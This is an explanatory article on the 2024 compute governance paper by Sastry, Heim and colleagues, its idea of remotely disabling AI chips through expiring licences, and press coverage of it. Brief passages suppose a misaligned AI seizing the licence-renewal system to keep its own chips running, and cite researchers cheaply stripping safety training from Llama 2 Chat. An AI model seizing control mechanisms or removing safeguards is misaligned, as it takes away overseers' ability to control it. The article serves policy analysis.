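# "Remote kill switches for AI chips": what the 2024 compute governance paper said and how the press reported it

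## What was the paper behind the headlines?

In February 2024 the technology news site The Register published an article headlined "Someone had to say it: Scientists propose AI apocalypse kill switches". Other outlets picked up the story, including PC Gamer, whose article *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* credits The Register. In this coverage, a kill switch is a way to disable AI hardware remotely. The scientists in the headline were the nineteen people who wrote a policy paper of about a hundred pages.

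In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that computing hardware gives governments and other institutions a practical way to influence AI. They use "compute" to mean both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance means using control over that hardware, or knowledge of where it is and who uses it, to steer how people develop and use AI.

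### Who wrote it

The paper came out on 14 February 2024. Five authors listed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as an affiliation. Four worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford-based research non-profit, and four at the University of Cambridge. The rest, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, came from Oxford, Toronto, Montreal, Georgetown, Harvard and the ILINA Program. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge press release from the same day, three Cambridge institutes led the work together with OpenAI and GovAI.

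The authors note on the paper's first page that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by anyone's employer. Four of them, including Heim and Anderljung, also raise the point about OpenAI in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI's blog. They acknowledge that readers may suspect a bias towards the interests of AI developers, and call the suspicion "healthy". It has some substance. Critics of licences for using large amounts of compute, a prominent idea in the field, had already objected that licensing could shut out competitors and let big firms capture their regulator. The authors report those objections in the paper.

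### Why hardware?

Developers train an AI model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting it as they go, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. For the largest models, thousands of AI chips in a data centre share this work. The authors use "AI chips" to mean only high-end, data-centre-grade chips meant for AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in *A major new 19-author report argues that governing computing power*, contrasts these with the graphics processor in a PlayStation 5. The authors estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022.

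The case for governing these chips has two parts. One is that AI's abilities depend heavily on compute. The amount that developers used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double, so much of the growth came from spending more on bigger clusters. Developers kept spending because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

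The authors also argue that hardware is easier to control than any other input to AI. They compare compute with data, algorithms and human talent on four properties, and rate compute "high" on all four and the other inputs "high" on none.

Detectability comes first. A cluster big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide because it needs a large building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The authors' example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they calculate draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders can now do a fair amount of this detection with public material. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that the research group builds from satellite images and permits. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. That supports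 the authors' point, though more than half of the compute is still missing from the best public database. Satellite images also don't show which models run inside a data centre. The authors concede that owners would have to monitor and report what their machines do, which raises privacy problems.

Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. The authors cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability is the property most relevant to kill switches. A government that allows an export, or a company that makes a sale, normally gives up the power to exclude along with the chip. A disabling feature inside the chip would let someone keep that power after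 the chip has changed hands.

Compute is also quantifiable. Anyone who knows how many chips a cluster has, how fast each one runs and what share of that speed the software achieves can estimate how large a training run it could support. With the authors' figures for an H100 (990 trillion operations a second, at 30% utilisation), the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier performs about 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would need some 195 days to reach 10²⁶. When the paper appeared, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The authors estimate that renting enough compute to reach the threshold would cost at least $100 million, but their own inputs seem to give more than $500 million. The lower figure fits the training run of OpenAI's GPT-4, which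 they estimate at a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI uses the same kind of measurement to compare whole data centres in "H100 equivalents", and finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip. By comparison, the authors note, each dual-use good on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They also warn that the concentration could change, and that export controls give China a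 stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Huawei now runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its Ascend chips, though Epoch AI estimates that the centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

Most product regulation deals with harmful use. The authors focus on development because, they argue, a finished model is much harder to track than the cluster that trained it. A single copy runs on comparatively little hardware, and people can share or steal the file. The authors expect rules on use to exist as well, but think those rules alone would fail against the most severe risks.

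The authors acknowledge most of the argument's limits. Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The authors reply that the most capable models will still need the largest clusters as long as scaling up keeps improving them. This seems right, but it covers only the frontier. Capabilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier keep spreading to hardware that nobody governs, and for those the authors can only suggest using the time before they spread to build defences.

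### Twelve mechanisms

Governments were already using compute as a policy tool in 2024. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and both it and the European Union were subsidising chip factories. The authors wanted to map what else might be possible. They group the options by three capacities that compute could give a government. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence who gets to build what, and when, by shifting compute between countries and projects. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to rule violations. They describe four example mechanisms for each capacity.

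| Capacity | Mechanism | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Estimates from public information | Analysts infer who could build leading models from known data centres and chip holdings |
| Visibility | Reporting of training compute | Cloud providers and developers tell a regulator about very large training runs |
| Visibility | International AI chip registry | Makers and sellers record transfers of AI chips |
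| Visibility | Privacy-preserving workload monitoring | Operators show what kind of computation ran without exposing the data or code |
| Allocation | Advancing beneficial AI | Funders direct compute to fields such as public health or cyberdefence |
| Allocation | Redistributing access | Governments widen access to compute within and between countries |
| Allocation | Changing the pace of AI progress | Governments cap chip production, or buy up chips and release them gradually |
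| Allocation | Joint megaproject | States pool compute in a shared laboratory, a "CERN for AI" |
| Enforcement | Limits on chip-to-chip networking | Makers build chips that connect at full speed only to a set number of others |
| Enforcement | Hardware-based remote enforcement | A regulator checks from a distance that chips run lawfully, and disables or slows them if not |
| Enforcement | Multiparty control | A risky training run starts only after several parties approve it cryptographically |
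| Enforcement | Digital norm enforcement | Cloud companies limit or cut off customers who break the rules |

Remote enforcement, the idea behind the kill-switch headlines, is the tenth entry on this list and takes up three paragraphs of the paper. Other entries may be at least as drastic. In one version of the pace-setting mechanism, governments would buy most or all of the cutting-edge AI chips that leading manufacturers produce. The authors write that the CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of the power of international organisations in history.

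Some of the mechanisms were also much closer to practice than others, and reporting was the closest. Cloud providers would check who their large customers are and tell a regulator when someone uses enough compute to train a leading model. Executive Order 14110 already contained requirements of this kind. The authors' main worry about reporting is espionage, since a regulator's files on every frontier project would be a very attractive target. A chip registry would be a bigger step. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, so auditors could spot chips that had gone missing on the way to their declared owner. Each chip would need an identifier that smugglers couldn't remove or fake, and the authors don't say how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

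Three of the four enforcement mechanisms rely on what people in the field now call hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in a chip or its firmware that report on or limit its use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists networking limits, multiparty control and remote enforcement as such features, and adds location verification. Location verification shows where a chip is but does not let anyone turn it off, so a chip can have a hardware-enabled mechanism without having anything like a kill switch.

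### What the authors committed themselves to

The authors say in the introduction that they make their case "without prescribing specific policies". Just before listing the twelve mechanisms, they add that they "vary significantly in their views of which of these, if any, would be desirable". In the chapter on the mechanisms, they describe the ideas as brief and exploratory and focus on what is possible, leaving most of the discussion of what is desirable for later. In the conclusion, they call many of the ideas "sketches of possible directions for compute governance, not fully fledged policy proposals". Heim and colleagues say more bluntly in the GovAI summary that many of the mechanisms have had only cursory investigation.

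The rest of the paper mostly doesn't read like advocacy for the twelve ideas, so readers have less reason to discount these disclaimers, even though disclaimers are easy to write. The authors explain how the more intrusive mechanisms could go wrong, and they end their discussion of slowing AI down by calling it an open question whether anyone should have that power.

They do take a position on compute governance in general, mainly arguing that it can play an important part in governing AI. Three of the lead authors, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), restated the case a month later under a much less tentative title, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. They present governing hardware as a particularly important approach because it is feasible, but warn that intrusive versions could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

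The paper's firmest recommendations are limits on compute governance. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave consumer hardware and small-scale computing alone, and to protect privacy wherever they monitor large clusters. They would reserve advance controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They ask regulators to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and they want any control a government adopts to come with legal safeguards, such as judicial review and whistleblower protection.

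## How would an AI chip be disabled remotely, and what did the authors say against it?

An AI chip normally works for whoever has it. Under the remote enforcement that Sastry and colleagues outline, the chip would instead need a permission that expires. A regulator would renew the permission as long as the owner followed the rules. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or stop working.

The authors want to explore hardware for this because the usual limits on who may buy chips only work if a government knows in advance which buyers will misuse them, and determined buyers find ways around the limits. A feature inside the chip stays there after a sale, and the authors hope it would be hard to remove, since advanced chips are difficult to modify for the same reasons they are difficult to manufacture. Software is more flexible, but a hostile owner can change it much more easily.

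### A licence that runs out

The authors describe the mechanism in a few sentences and leave out most of the engineering. The parts would fit together roughly like this.

Each chip would carry a co-processor, a small separate circuit that handles security. It would store a digital certificate that serves as the chip's licence. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the certificate's cryptographic signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An owner therefore couldn't forge a licence without stealing the secret key.

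The chip could also attest to its own use by sending the regulator a signed report that it is running legitimately. The authors think existing technology could support this, and they cite work on hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that guard cryptographic keys) and trusted execution environments (isolated areas of a processor).

The chip's licence would last for a fixed period. The regulator would decide whether to renew it, and the chip's producer could run the system that delivers renewals. If the licence expired or was illegitimate, the chip would not work or would run at reduced performance. The regulator could tighten or relax the rules on permitted uses years after a chip left the factory, because the changes would arrive as updates to its firmware, the low-level software that controls a device.

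The paper uses export controls as its example. Governments aim these at whole countries and companies because they can't reliably monitor what a buyer does with a chip. The controls therefore block harmless research along with dangerous work, cost chip companies revenue and can leave researchers from certain backgrounds feeling targeted. If chips themselves enforced conditions on their use, governments could in principle let more buyers have them.

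That is also the hardest part to believe, because checking what a chip is being used for is much harder than checking the date on a certificate. In their discussion of monitoring, the authors say that a chip only receives very low-level instructions, and they concede in a footnote that no mechanism can tell "good AI" from "bad AI". They mention preventing chips from training models on biological data, but don't explain how a chip would recognise such data. In a more plausible version, chips keep signed logs of their work, people inspect the logs and judge the use, and the licence is used only to enforce their decision.

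The check could also run outside the chip. The authors add in another footnote that higher-level software could enforce rules across a data centre, and that many cloud providers already run something similar. This would be far easier to introduce, but it depends on the operator's cooperation, so it would do little about smuggled chips.

Suppose a chipmaker exports 10,000 chips to a foreign cloud company, each with a 90-day licence. (The numbers are invented.) On day 30 the company secretly resells 2,000 of them to a buyer that the export rules exclude. On day 75 an inspector counts the chips and finds that 2,000 are missing, and the regulator tells the chipmaker to renew licences only for the remaining 8,000. The resold chips keep running until day 90, so the buyer gets 60 days of use from them before they stop.

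Disconnecting the resold chips from the internet wouldn't have kept them working, because they stop when no new certificate arrives, even if nobody sends an "off" command. But only the inspection revealed the resale, and without it the chipmaker might have gone on renewing the licence. This is one reason the authors say that technical enforcement can't work without traditional enforcement.

The length of the licence also matters a lot. With seven-day licences, the resold chips would have stopped by day 82. But the 10,000 chips would then need about 520,000 renewals a year instead of about 40,000, and a week-long failure of the chipmaker's system would shut down every lawful customer's chips. The authors don't suggest a length. They also don't say what should happen to a lawful owner who can't connect, or how to stop an owner from setting back the chip's clock.

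### The same mechanism under attack

Suppose instead that all 10,000 chips are running lawfully in the data centre that bought them. An attacker breaks into the chipmaker's renewal system and blocks this customer's licence renewals. If all the licences expire on the same day, the whole data centre stops that day. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over the 90 days, about 110 chips stop working each day, which might look like an ordinary fault at first. An attacker who stole the keys for signing firmware could do more damage by sending out an update that treats normal work as a violation.

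In all of these cases, the chips would be working as designed, because they would respond to a missing certificate in the same way whether a regulator or a criminal had withheld it.

Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that malicious actors could use a remote disabling mechanism to shut down or manipulate computing infrastructure, which could cause large financial losses and, in some scenarios, endanger people. The possible attackers they list include misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. This is awkward because they consider the mechanism mainly for catastrophic risks from AI. An AI system that gained control of license renewals could presumably keep its own chips licensed while cutting off everyone else's.

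The press's term, "kill switches", also appears in a warning of this kind. It occurs once in the paper's body text, figure captions and appendices, in Section 5.A, on the limitations of compute governance. Under the heading of risks from centralised power, the authors write that "remote enforcement mechanisms like kill switches can introduce security risks" and open the way to control or manipulation. When they describe the mechanism in Section 4.C, they write about disabling chips instead, but the wording in 5.A shows that they regard a kill switch as a kind of remote enforcement.

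In both places they cite "Who Controls the off Switch?", a 2010 conference paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria about smart meters for gas and electricity. Utilities liked these meters because they made it easier to take readings and control supply when demand was high. The Register (2010) reported that Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, warned that the meters also created a "strategic vulnerability", because hackers might be able to switch off parts of the supply remotely. The parallel with AI chips is close, because in both cases anyone who takes over the central control system can control a very large number of devices.

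### The other objections

The rightful holder of the switch might also abuse it, and Sastry and colleagues list abuse of power among the mechanism's significant downsides. In their general discussion of centralised control over compute, they expect powerful actors, including corporations, to try to use the state's authority for their own ends. They also note that concentrated power has historically helped to suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Chip producers could gain power over their customers too, because the paper notes that the same mechanism could automatically enforce a producer's terms of service. Sastry and colleagues present this as a benefit to producers, but it could be a disadvantage to a customer in a commercial dispute with the only supplier of a chip.

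The problem is worse between countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals in this field, describes the main objection to remote disabling as political, since many states would refuse to give someone else that much leverage over them. One answer would be to require several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip. According to the survey, people have proposed such arrangements but haven't designed them in detail.

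The authors also name loss of privacy as a downside. A report on what a chip is doing can reveal a company's trade secrets or its customers' data, and a regulator who wants to know more about how the chip is used needs a more detailed report.

The authors call technically enabled enforcement "highly speculative" and say that nobody has proved it feasible or robust. They also expect any technical addition to a chip to bring new security risks. The 2026 survey still describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a specific design, acknowledges significant engineering and policy challenges, including that hardware takes years to design and that new AI chips take even longer to displace old ones. Even if the switch worked perfectly, a large stock of chips would therefore lack one for years.

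The authors also expect people to evade strict controls on compute by smuggling chips, renting them through the cloud or using larger numbers of weaker ones. They don't say this about remote disabling in particular, but it seems likely to apply there too. A chip that a foreign regulator can stop is worth less to a buyer than the same chip without a switch, so a rival manufacturer could advertise that its chips have none. In an appendix on research directions, the authors ask which measures would cause the most "regulatory flight", where activity moves to places with lighter rules.

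Some dangerous AI work uses too little computing power to be covered by rules about large training runs. The authors cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers, with $200 and a single graphics processor, removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a publicly released Meta model. The modified model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. To prevent this with chip licences, a regulator would have to monitor nearly everyone's ordinary computing, which the authors explicitly say they don't want.

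The authors say that disabling chips remotely could help where AI poses catastrophic risks, but that it may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. They would limit it, "if this approach is desirable at all", to a specific subset of AI development, such as cases where enforcement has to be fast.

### Would the guardrails help?

Sastry and colleagues wrote their guardrails for compute governance in general, but most have fairly clear implications for remote disabling. Excluding consumer hardware would keep the feature out of gaming cards and laptops. Reserving preventive controls for harms too large to compensate would rule out disabling chips over ordinary offences, which can be dealt with afterwards through fines.

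On privacy, the authors hope that new technology could let a chip report very little, perhaps just a single bit showing whether a computation followed the rules. If this worked, the mechanism would be much less useful for surveillance but just as useful for coercion, because a regulator can refuse to renew a data centre's licences without knowing anything about it.

The legal safeguards address that more directly. The authors want the law to limit, where possible, which controls a regulator may use, what information it may request and whom it may regulate. Besides judicial review, they suggest public consultation on new rules, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, and public reports. These would make it harder to abuse a switch openly. But a court case can easily last longer than a 90-day licence, so an owner whose renewal was wrongly refused might lose the use of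 the chips long before winning the case, unless the law kept licences valid during an appeal.

None of these safeguards would stop the attacker in the example above, who could use a stolen signing key without consulting the public. The authors tell policymakers to design with information security in mind, by using secure channels and limiting access to sensitive material, but this advice is mostly about preventing leaks. They offer no specific protection against someone seizing control of the switch. They recommend pilot studies before anyone relies on compute governance measures at scale, and compare such studies to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether seismic instruments could monitor nuclear tests. A useful pilot of remote disabling would probably have to include people trying to break the mechanism.

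### Enforcement without a remote off switch

The authors describe three other ways to enforce rules through compute, and these give people quite different powers. Two summaries by some of the same authors, Heim and colleagues' GovAI post and later article *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, discuss multiparty control and limits on networking as examples of enforcement but leave out remote disabling.

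With limits on networking, a buyer could use an approved group of chips normally, but the links between groups would be too slow to join many of them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. Nobody would need to contact the chips after the sale, so there would be no renewal system to attack or abuse. The US government showed some interest in this approach when it revised its export controls and asked for public comments on technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips.

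The limit is hard to set. A determined developer can work around one that is too loose, but an overly tight limit cripples scientific computing that also needs many connected chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the literature still contains no quantitative analysis of where to set it.

Under multiparty control, a large training run would need cryptographic signatures from multiple parties before it could begin. The authors suggest regulators, independent auditors or an international body for this role, and describe the arrangement as sharing a metaphorical "start switch". The technology could resemble that of remote enforcement, since in both cases the chip would check a signature.

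The authors compare multiparty control, not remote disabling, to the permissive action links used on nuclear weapons. These links require several authorised people to unlock a weapon before anyone can use it, which reduces the chance that one person's mistake or malice sets off a catastrophe. The comparison fits multiparty control reasonably well, because both are meant to prevent something dangerous from starting without agreement. It offers no precedent for a regulator remotely turning off chips that are already running in somebody else's data centre.

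The authors see multiparty control as speculative too, and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It would stop a lone developer from taking a huge risk on everyone's behalf, but it would also give each party with a veto enormous power over technical progress. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects in other fields, citing work on permits for chip factories. The people voting would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and some of those details would be commercial secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might solve this problem, but the authors say that this needs more research.

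The remaining idea, which they call digital norm enforcement, needs no new chips. Cloud companies would cap how much compute a customer can use, or require the customer to meet conditions first. For example, a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results for its model. If a violation was discovered, the cloud company could restrict access at any time. The authors would prefer regulators to set the conditions, because cloud companies earn money by granting access and so have a reason to be lenient.

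For a customer who rents chips, losing access this way would feel much like having them disabled. But the cloud company owns the hardware and can already cut customers off, whereas remote enforcement would let an outsider stop chips that belong to someone else. In their discussion of reporting rules, the authors also describe how regulators could work with a cloud provider in an emergency to shut down a harmful AI system immediately and find out who deployed it, much as authorities take down the servers behind an illegal drug market. This would stop the model but leave the chips available to other customers.

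## How accurate was the press coverage?

Reporters had two main sources on 14 February 2024, the paper and a press release that Cambridge published with it. Outlets that stayed close to the release mostly conveyed how tentative the ideas were. Those that put kill switches in the headline made bigger mistakes, especially about what the switch would be for. However, one of the articles with a calmer headline badly muddled the paper's chapter on risks.

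### What Cambridge told reporters

The University of Cambridge press release opens with the international registry of AI chips, followed by limits on networking and then the shared "start switch" for training runs. Much later, half a sentence mentions technology that allows "remote disabling of AI chips in extreme circumstances". The release never uses the term "kill switch". Near the end, it says that the authors consider their suggestions "exploratory" and that all of them have potential downsides, such as leaks of proprietary data.

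Cambridge's press release is a fair summary of a hundred-page paper, though it is firmer in places. It describes the report as "calling for regulation" of compute, while the authors wrote that they weren't prescribing specific policies. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, says in the release that governing AI models once they are deployed "could prove futile, like chasing shadows", but the paper leaves room for rules on use.

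The phrase "in extreme circumstances" is also ambiguous. In the paper, the extreme condition is mainly about whether anyone should build the mechanism at all. Once it existed, chips would need their licences renewed even when there was no crisis. The phrase suggests instead a button that someone would press only in an emergency.

### Registry or kill switch?

Several outlets kept the order of Cambridge's press release. Health Tech World's *Aim AI policies at hardware to ensure safety, experts say* (2024) reproduced the release with few changes. In *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, for the electronics site eeNews Europe, Flaherty kept the qualifiers "extreme circumstances" and "exploratory". He added that the ideas could significantly affect chip designers, including up to 80 AI chip start-ups. The business technology site Verdict led with the regulation of hardware and didn't mention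 remote disabling.

The Register's headline, the only part of its article compared here, used the phrase "AI apocalypse kill switches". PC Gamer described kill switches "to prevent that whole Skynet thing from playing out", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. HotHardware and Giant Freakin Robot also linked kill switches to disaster, with the headlines *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* and *AI Apocalypse Kill Switches Could Save Humanity*.

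Remote disabling is one of twelve ideas in the paper, but anyone who read only these headlines would have taken it for the main one. The outlets that led with the registry, another of the twelve, were selective too, but they were following the emphasis of the authors' own institutions.

The Next Web led with the registry but made other mistakes. Its headline, *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024), is based on a remark in the release that unique identifiers could help prevent industrial espionage and chip smuggling. An identifier could help an auditor trace a smuggled chip, but neither the article nor the release explains how it would stop a spy. In their chapter on risks, Sastry and colleagues are more worried that compute governance could make espionage easier. The Next Web also reported a warning that regulators were "overlooking hardware", but according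 to the release, governments in the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom had begun to focus on compute over the previous year.

### How sketches became proposals

PC Gamer's headline credits the kill switch proposal to "several academic institutions", and Giant Freakin Robot credits it to the University of Cambridge. Both are wrong, because the paper's nineteen authors weren't speaking for their employers.

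insideHPC's *AI Governance Proposal* (2024) quotes the authors' recommended safeguards, which most of the kill-switch coverage left out, but it makes a different mistake about who wrote the paper. It names Girish Sastry as the contributor from OpenAI, whereas five authors list the company as an affiliation. A reader trying to judge whether the AI industry had influenced the paper would have come away with the wrong impression.

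The authors had no common view on whether governments should adopt the idea, though the word "proposal" suggests that they wanted this. Even careful articles could be inconsistent in their wording. In *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like*, written for the security news site Dark Reading, Shah first calls the ideas "exploratory" and in the next sentence calls them "recommendations". The paper's actual recommendations are mostly about keeping compute governance within limits.

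Some outlets also left out the paper's caveats. Sastry and colleagues write that modified chips "may be able to support" remote checks and shutdowns. PC Gamer starts its quotation just after those words and writes instead that the chips "could" report to a regulator and stop working if their use wasn't legitimate. This is a small change, because "could" is still tentative. A larger problem is that the article omits all of the paper's warnings, including the one about attackers taking over the mechanism.

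PC Gamer's writer is also more enthusiastic about the idea than Sastry and colleagues are, calling such safeguards "the sensible thing to do". The article adds that existing measures such as US export restrictions on AI chips "seem to be working effectively", but the paper describes buyers already getting around those restrictions.

In other respects PC Gamer is more informative than the press release, because it correctly explains how the renewable certificate would work.

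### Two mechanisms merged into one

PC Gamer first describes remote disabling and multiparty control separately, and correctly applies the comparison with nuclear weapons to multiparty control. Towards the end, however, it recommends a kill switch or remote lock "agreed upon and regulated by multiple bodies", which does not appear in the paper. The paper describes several parties approving the start of a training run, but doesn't say that anyone besides the regulator would have to agree to a decision about chip licences.

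The combined version sounds safer than what the paper describes, because a single government would find it harder to abuse the power. A reader of PC Gamer would have thought this protection was already part of the plan.

Giant Freakin Robot merged the two from the start by likening the kill switches to devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Its opening and PC Gamer's both pair kill switches with "lockouts", so the articles may share a source.

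Something similar happened to the "start switch". Cambridge explained in its press release that the switch would let several parties veto risky AI before training begins. Flaherty shortened the term to "switch" but kept the explanation. The Next Web seems to have turned it into "smart switches" that "terminate dangerous use", which means stopping AI that is already running rather than withholding permission to start.

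The paper uses the word "switch" for both ideas and describes them one after the other, so a reporter could easily have taken them for one device.

### A rule for chip owners, or a defence against rogue AI?

The most serious error was about what would trigger the switch. According to HotHardware, regulators could check the legitimacy of an AI and "shut it down remotely if it begins misbehaving". In the paper, the regulator checks whether a set of chips is "operated legitimately". The chips stop if the person or company running them breaks the rules.

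A switch that checks licences and one that responds to an AI's behaviour can lead to opposite results. If a developer has valid licences but its new model starts deceiving users, the chips would keep running, because a certificate check can't detect deception. They would stop only if a person noticed the problem and a regulator then refused the next renewal. If a smuggler used resold chips for weather forecasts, those chips could lose their licences even though the AI had caused no harm.

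Sastry and colleagues do consider catastrophic risks from AI, so HotHardware didn't invent the connection. But their paragraphs on remote enforcement mention misaligned AI systems only as attackers that might turn the mechanism against its owners. The paper's closest idea to HotHardware's description is the emergency shutdown of a harmful AI system with its cloud provider's help, which wouldn't need special chips.

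Giant Freakin Robot took the same misunderstanding further. The paper says regulators might benefit from being able to disable chips "in situations where AI systems pose catastrophic risks". The article changed this to "scenarios where an AI apocalypse is imminent". A risk can last for years without any disaster being imminent, and chipmakers would have to build in the mechanism long before an emergency for it to be useful.

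PC Gamer's version of this mistake concerns AI models that companies have already released. The article recounts how Microsoft and Meta executives avoided a House of Lords committee's question about whether they could recall an unsafe model, then suggests a kill switch as a way to reduce such risks. A kill switch might work for a model that runs only in data centres with licensed chips, but it wouldn't recall a model that anyone can download, because people could run their copies on other hardware. The paper raises this problem in an appendix comparing AI chips with uranium. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), someone with moderate expertise can use the model without the huge amount of compute needed to train it.

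HotHardware also reported that a chip might disable itself if someone modified it to get around the rules. This looks like a misreading of "modified AI chips", which in the paper means chips that have the enforcement feature. The article also presents the certificate as an additional proposal, but in the paper the certificate is how remote disabling would work.

HotHardware covered the drawbacks better than PC Gamer. It reported that, according to the paper, not every idea was feasible or free of problems. It also warned that kill switches could give hackers "a juicy target" and let repressive governments shut down projects they disliked. HotHardware didn't mention that the paper raises much the same concerns about security and abuse of power, so a reader might have thought that the scientists had overlooked them.

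### A calm headline and a muddled article

The Tom's Hardware headline, *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, is much more restrained, although the line below it is a mock quotation asking companies to stop making faster AI hardware. The article correctly describes kill switches as a way to deactivate hardware that someone is using maliciously. It also explains the main security problem more clearly than any other article discussed here, pointing out that a criminal who gained control of a kill switch could disable legitimate users' chips.

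Much of the Tom's Hardware article summarises the paper's chapter on the risks of compute governance, but the article introduces them as risks of AI. Under "negative economic impacts", the paper warns that restricting access to compute could slow economic growth, and cites an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10% of US GDP. Tom's Hardware uses the same figure in a point about AI disrupting the labour market, which turns a drawback of regulating AI into a reason to regulate it.

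The Tom's Hardware article then presents the chip registry and kill switches as solutions to the problems on its list, the first of which is the threat to privacy. In the paper, the registry is one of the measures that threaten privacy, and the proposed solutions are guardrails, such as leaving consumer hardware alone. The article doesn't mention that guardrail, and a reader commented below it, "Don't let them gimp consumer hardware."

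Tom's Hardware also objects that a kill switch assumes outsiders can reach the hardware, which may not be true. This would be a good objection to a switch that waits for an "off" command, but it is weaker against an expiring licence.

Verdict was unusual in asking for an outside opinion. Victor Botev, chief technology officer of the AI company Iris.ai, told the publication that regulating hardware alone wouldn't be enough, and pointed to smaller models built for particular fields. This is a fair point, but the paper includes a similar one.

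### The case for the headlines

The kill-switch headlines had a basis in the paper, which describes disabling AI chips remotely. The paper also uses the term "kill switch", though in a warning.

Even "propose" is easier to defend than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues include a disclaimer in their conclusion, but they introduce multiparty control, which follows remote enforcement, as "another future-oriented, speculative proposal". This implies that remote enforcement was also a proposal, in their loose sense of the word. The Register's "apocalypse" is an exaggeration, but it conveys that they were thinking about catastrophes and not everyday offences.

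Editors also have good reason to lead with whatever readers will find most striking. Remote disabling raises an obvious question about who should control other people's computers, while a registry sounds bureaucratic. But editors overlooked another striking idea, that governments might buy most of the world's leading AI chips.

The headlines were more misleading about how new the idea was. On 25 January, almost three weeks before the paper came out, Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reported for WIRED on a similar plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That plan also relied on chip licences that a government or international regulator would renew periodically. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS paper, told Knight that the system could also allow a developer to deploy a model only if it had scored well enough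 on a safety evaluation. This is closer to judging the AI itself than anything in the later paper's account of remote enforcement, but the test would come before deployment, so it wouldn't be a way to stop an AI that had started to misbehave.

### Did the authors respond?

None of the nineteen authors seems to have replied publicly to the kill-switch headlines. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *What role can “compute” play in AI governance?*, dated 1 March 2024, lists all their names but appears to be the same general summary that the Leverhulme Centre published. Later that month, three of the lead authors restated their case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* without discussing remote disabling.

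The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence summary mentions "remote enforcement" once, in a list of technical developments that could make enforcement "less burdensome and more targeted". It warns in general terms about privacy and concentrated power, but doesn't explain that remote enforcement could mean turning off someone's chips. A reader who used it to check a headline about kill switches could easily have concluded that the press had made them up.

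## What has become of the idea since 2024?

People now use "kill switch" to mean disabling a chip, verifying a chip's location, or shutting down an AI model. Since 2024, researchers have worked out in much more detail how to disable chips, but the US Congress has moved towards location checks, which can't turn anything off. Shutting down a model differs from both because it doesn't need special chips.

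### Two designs for a chip licence

By March 2024, two American think tanks had published designs for disabling chips. Both designs use a licence that expires, like the scheme Sastry and colleagues outline.

RAND's version, called offline licensing, limits how much work a chip can do on each licence instead of how long the licence lasts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter on the chip that measures use by counting something such as arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, energy, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). Many modern AI chips already track several of these. When the count reached the licensed amount, the chip would shut down or slow until its owner loaded a new licence.

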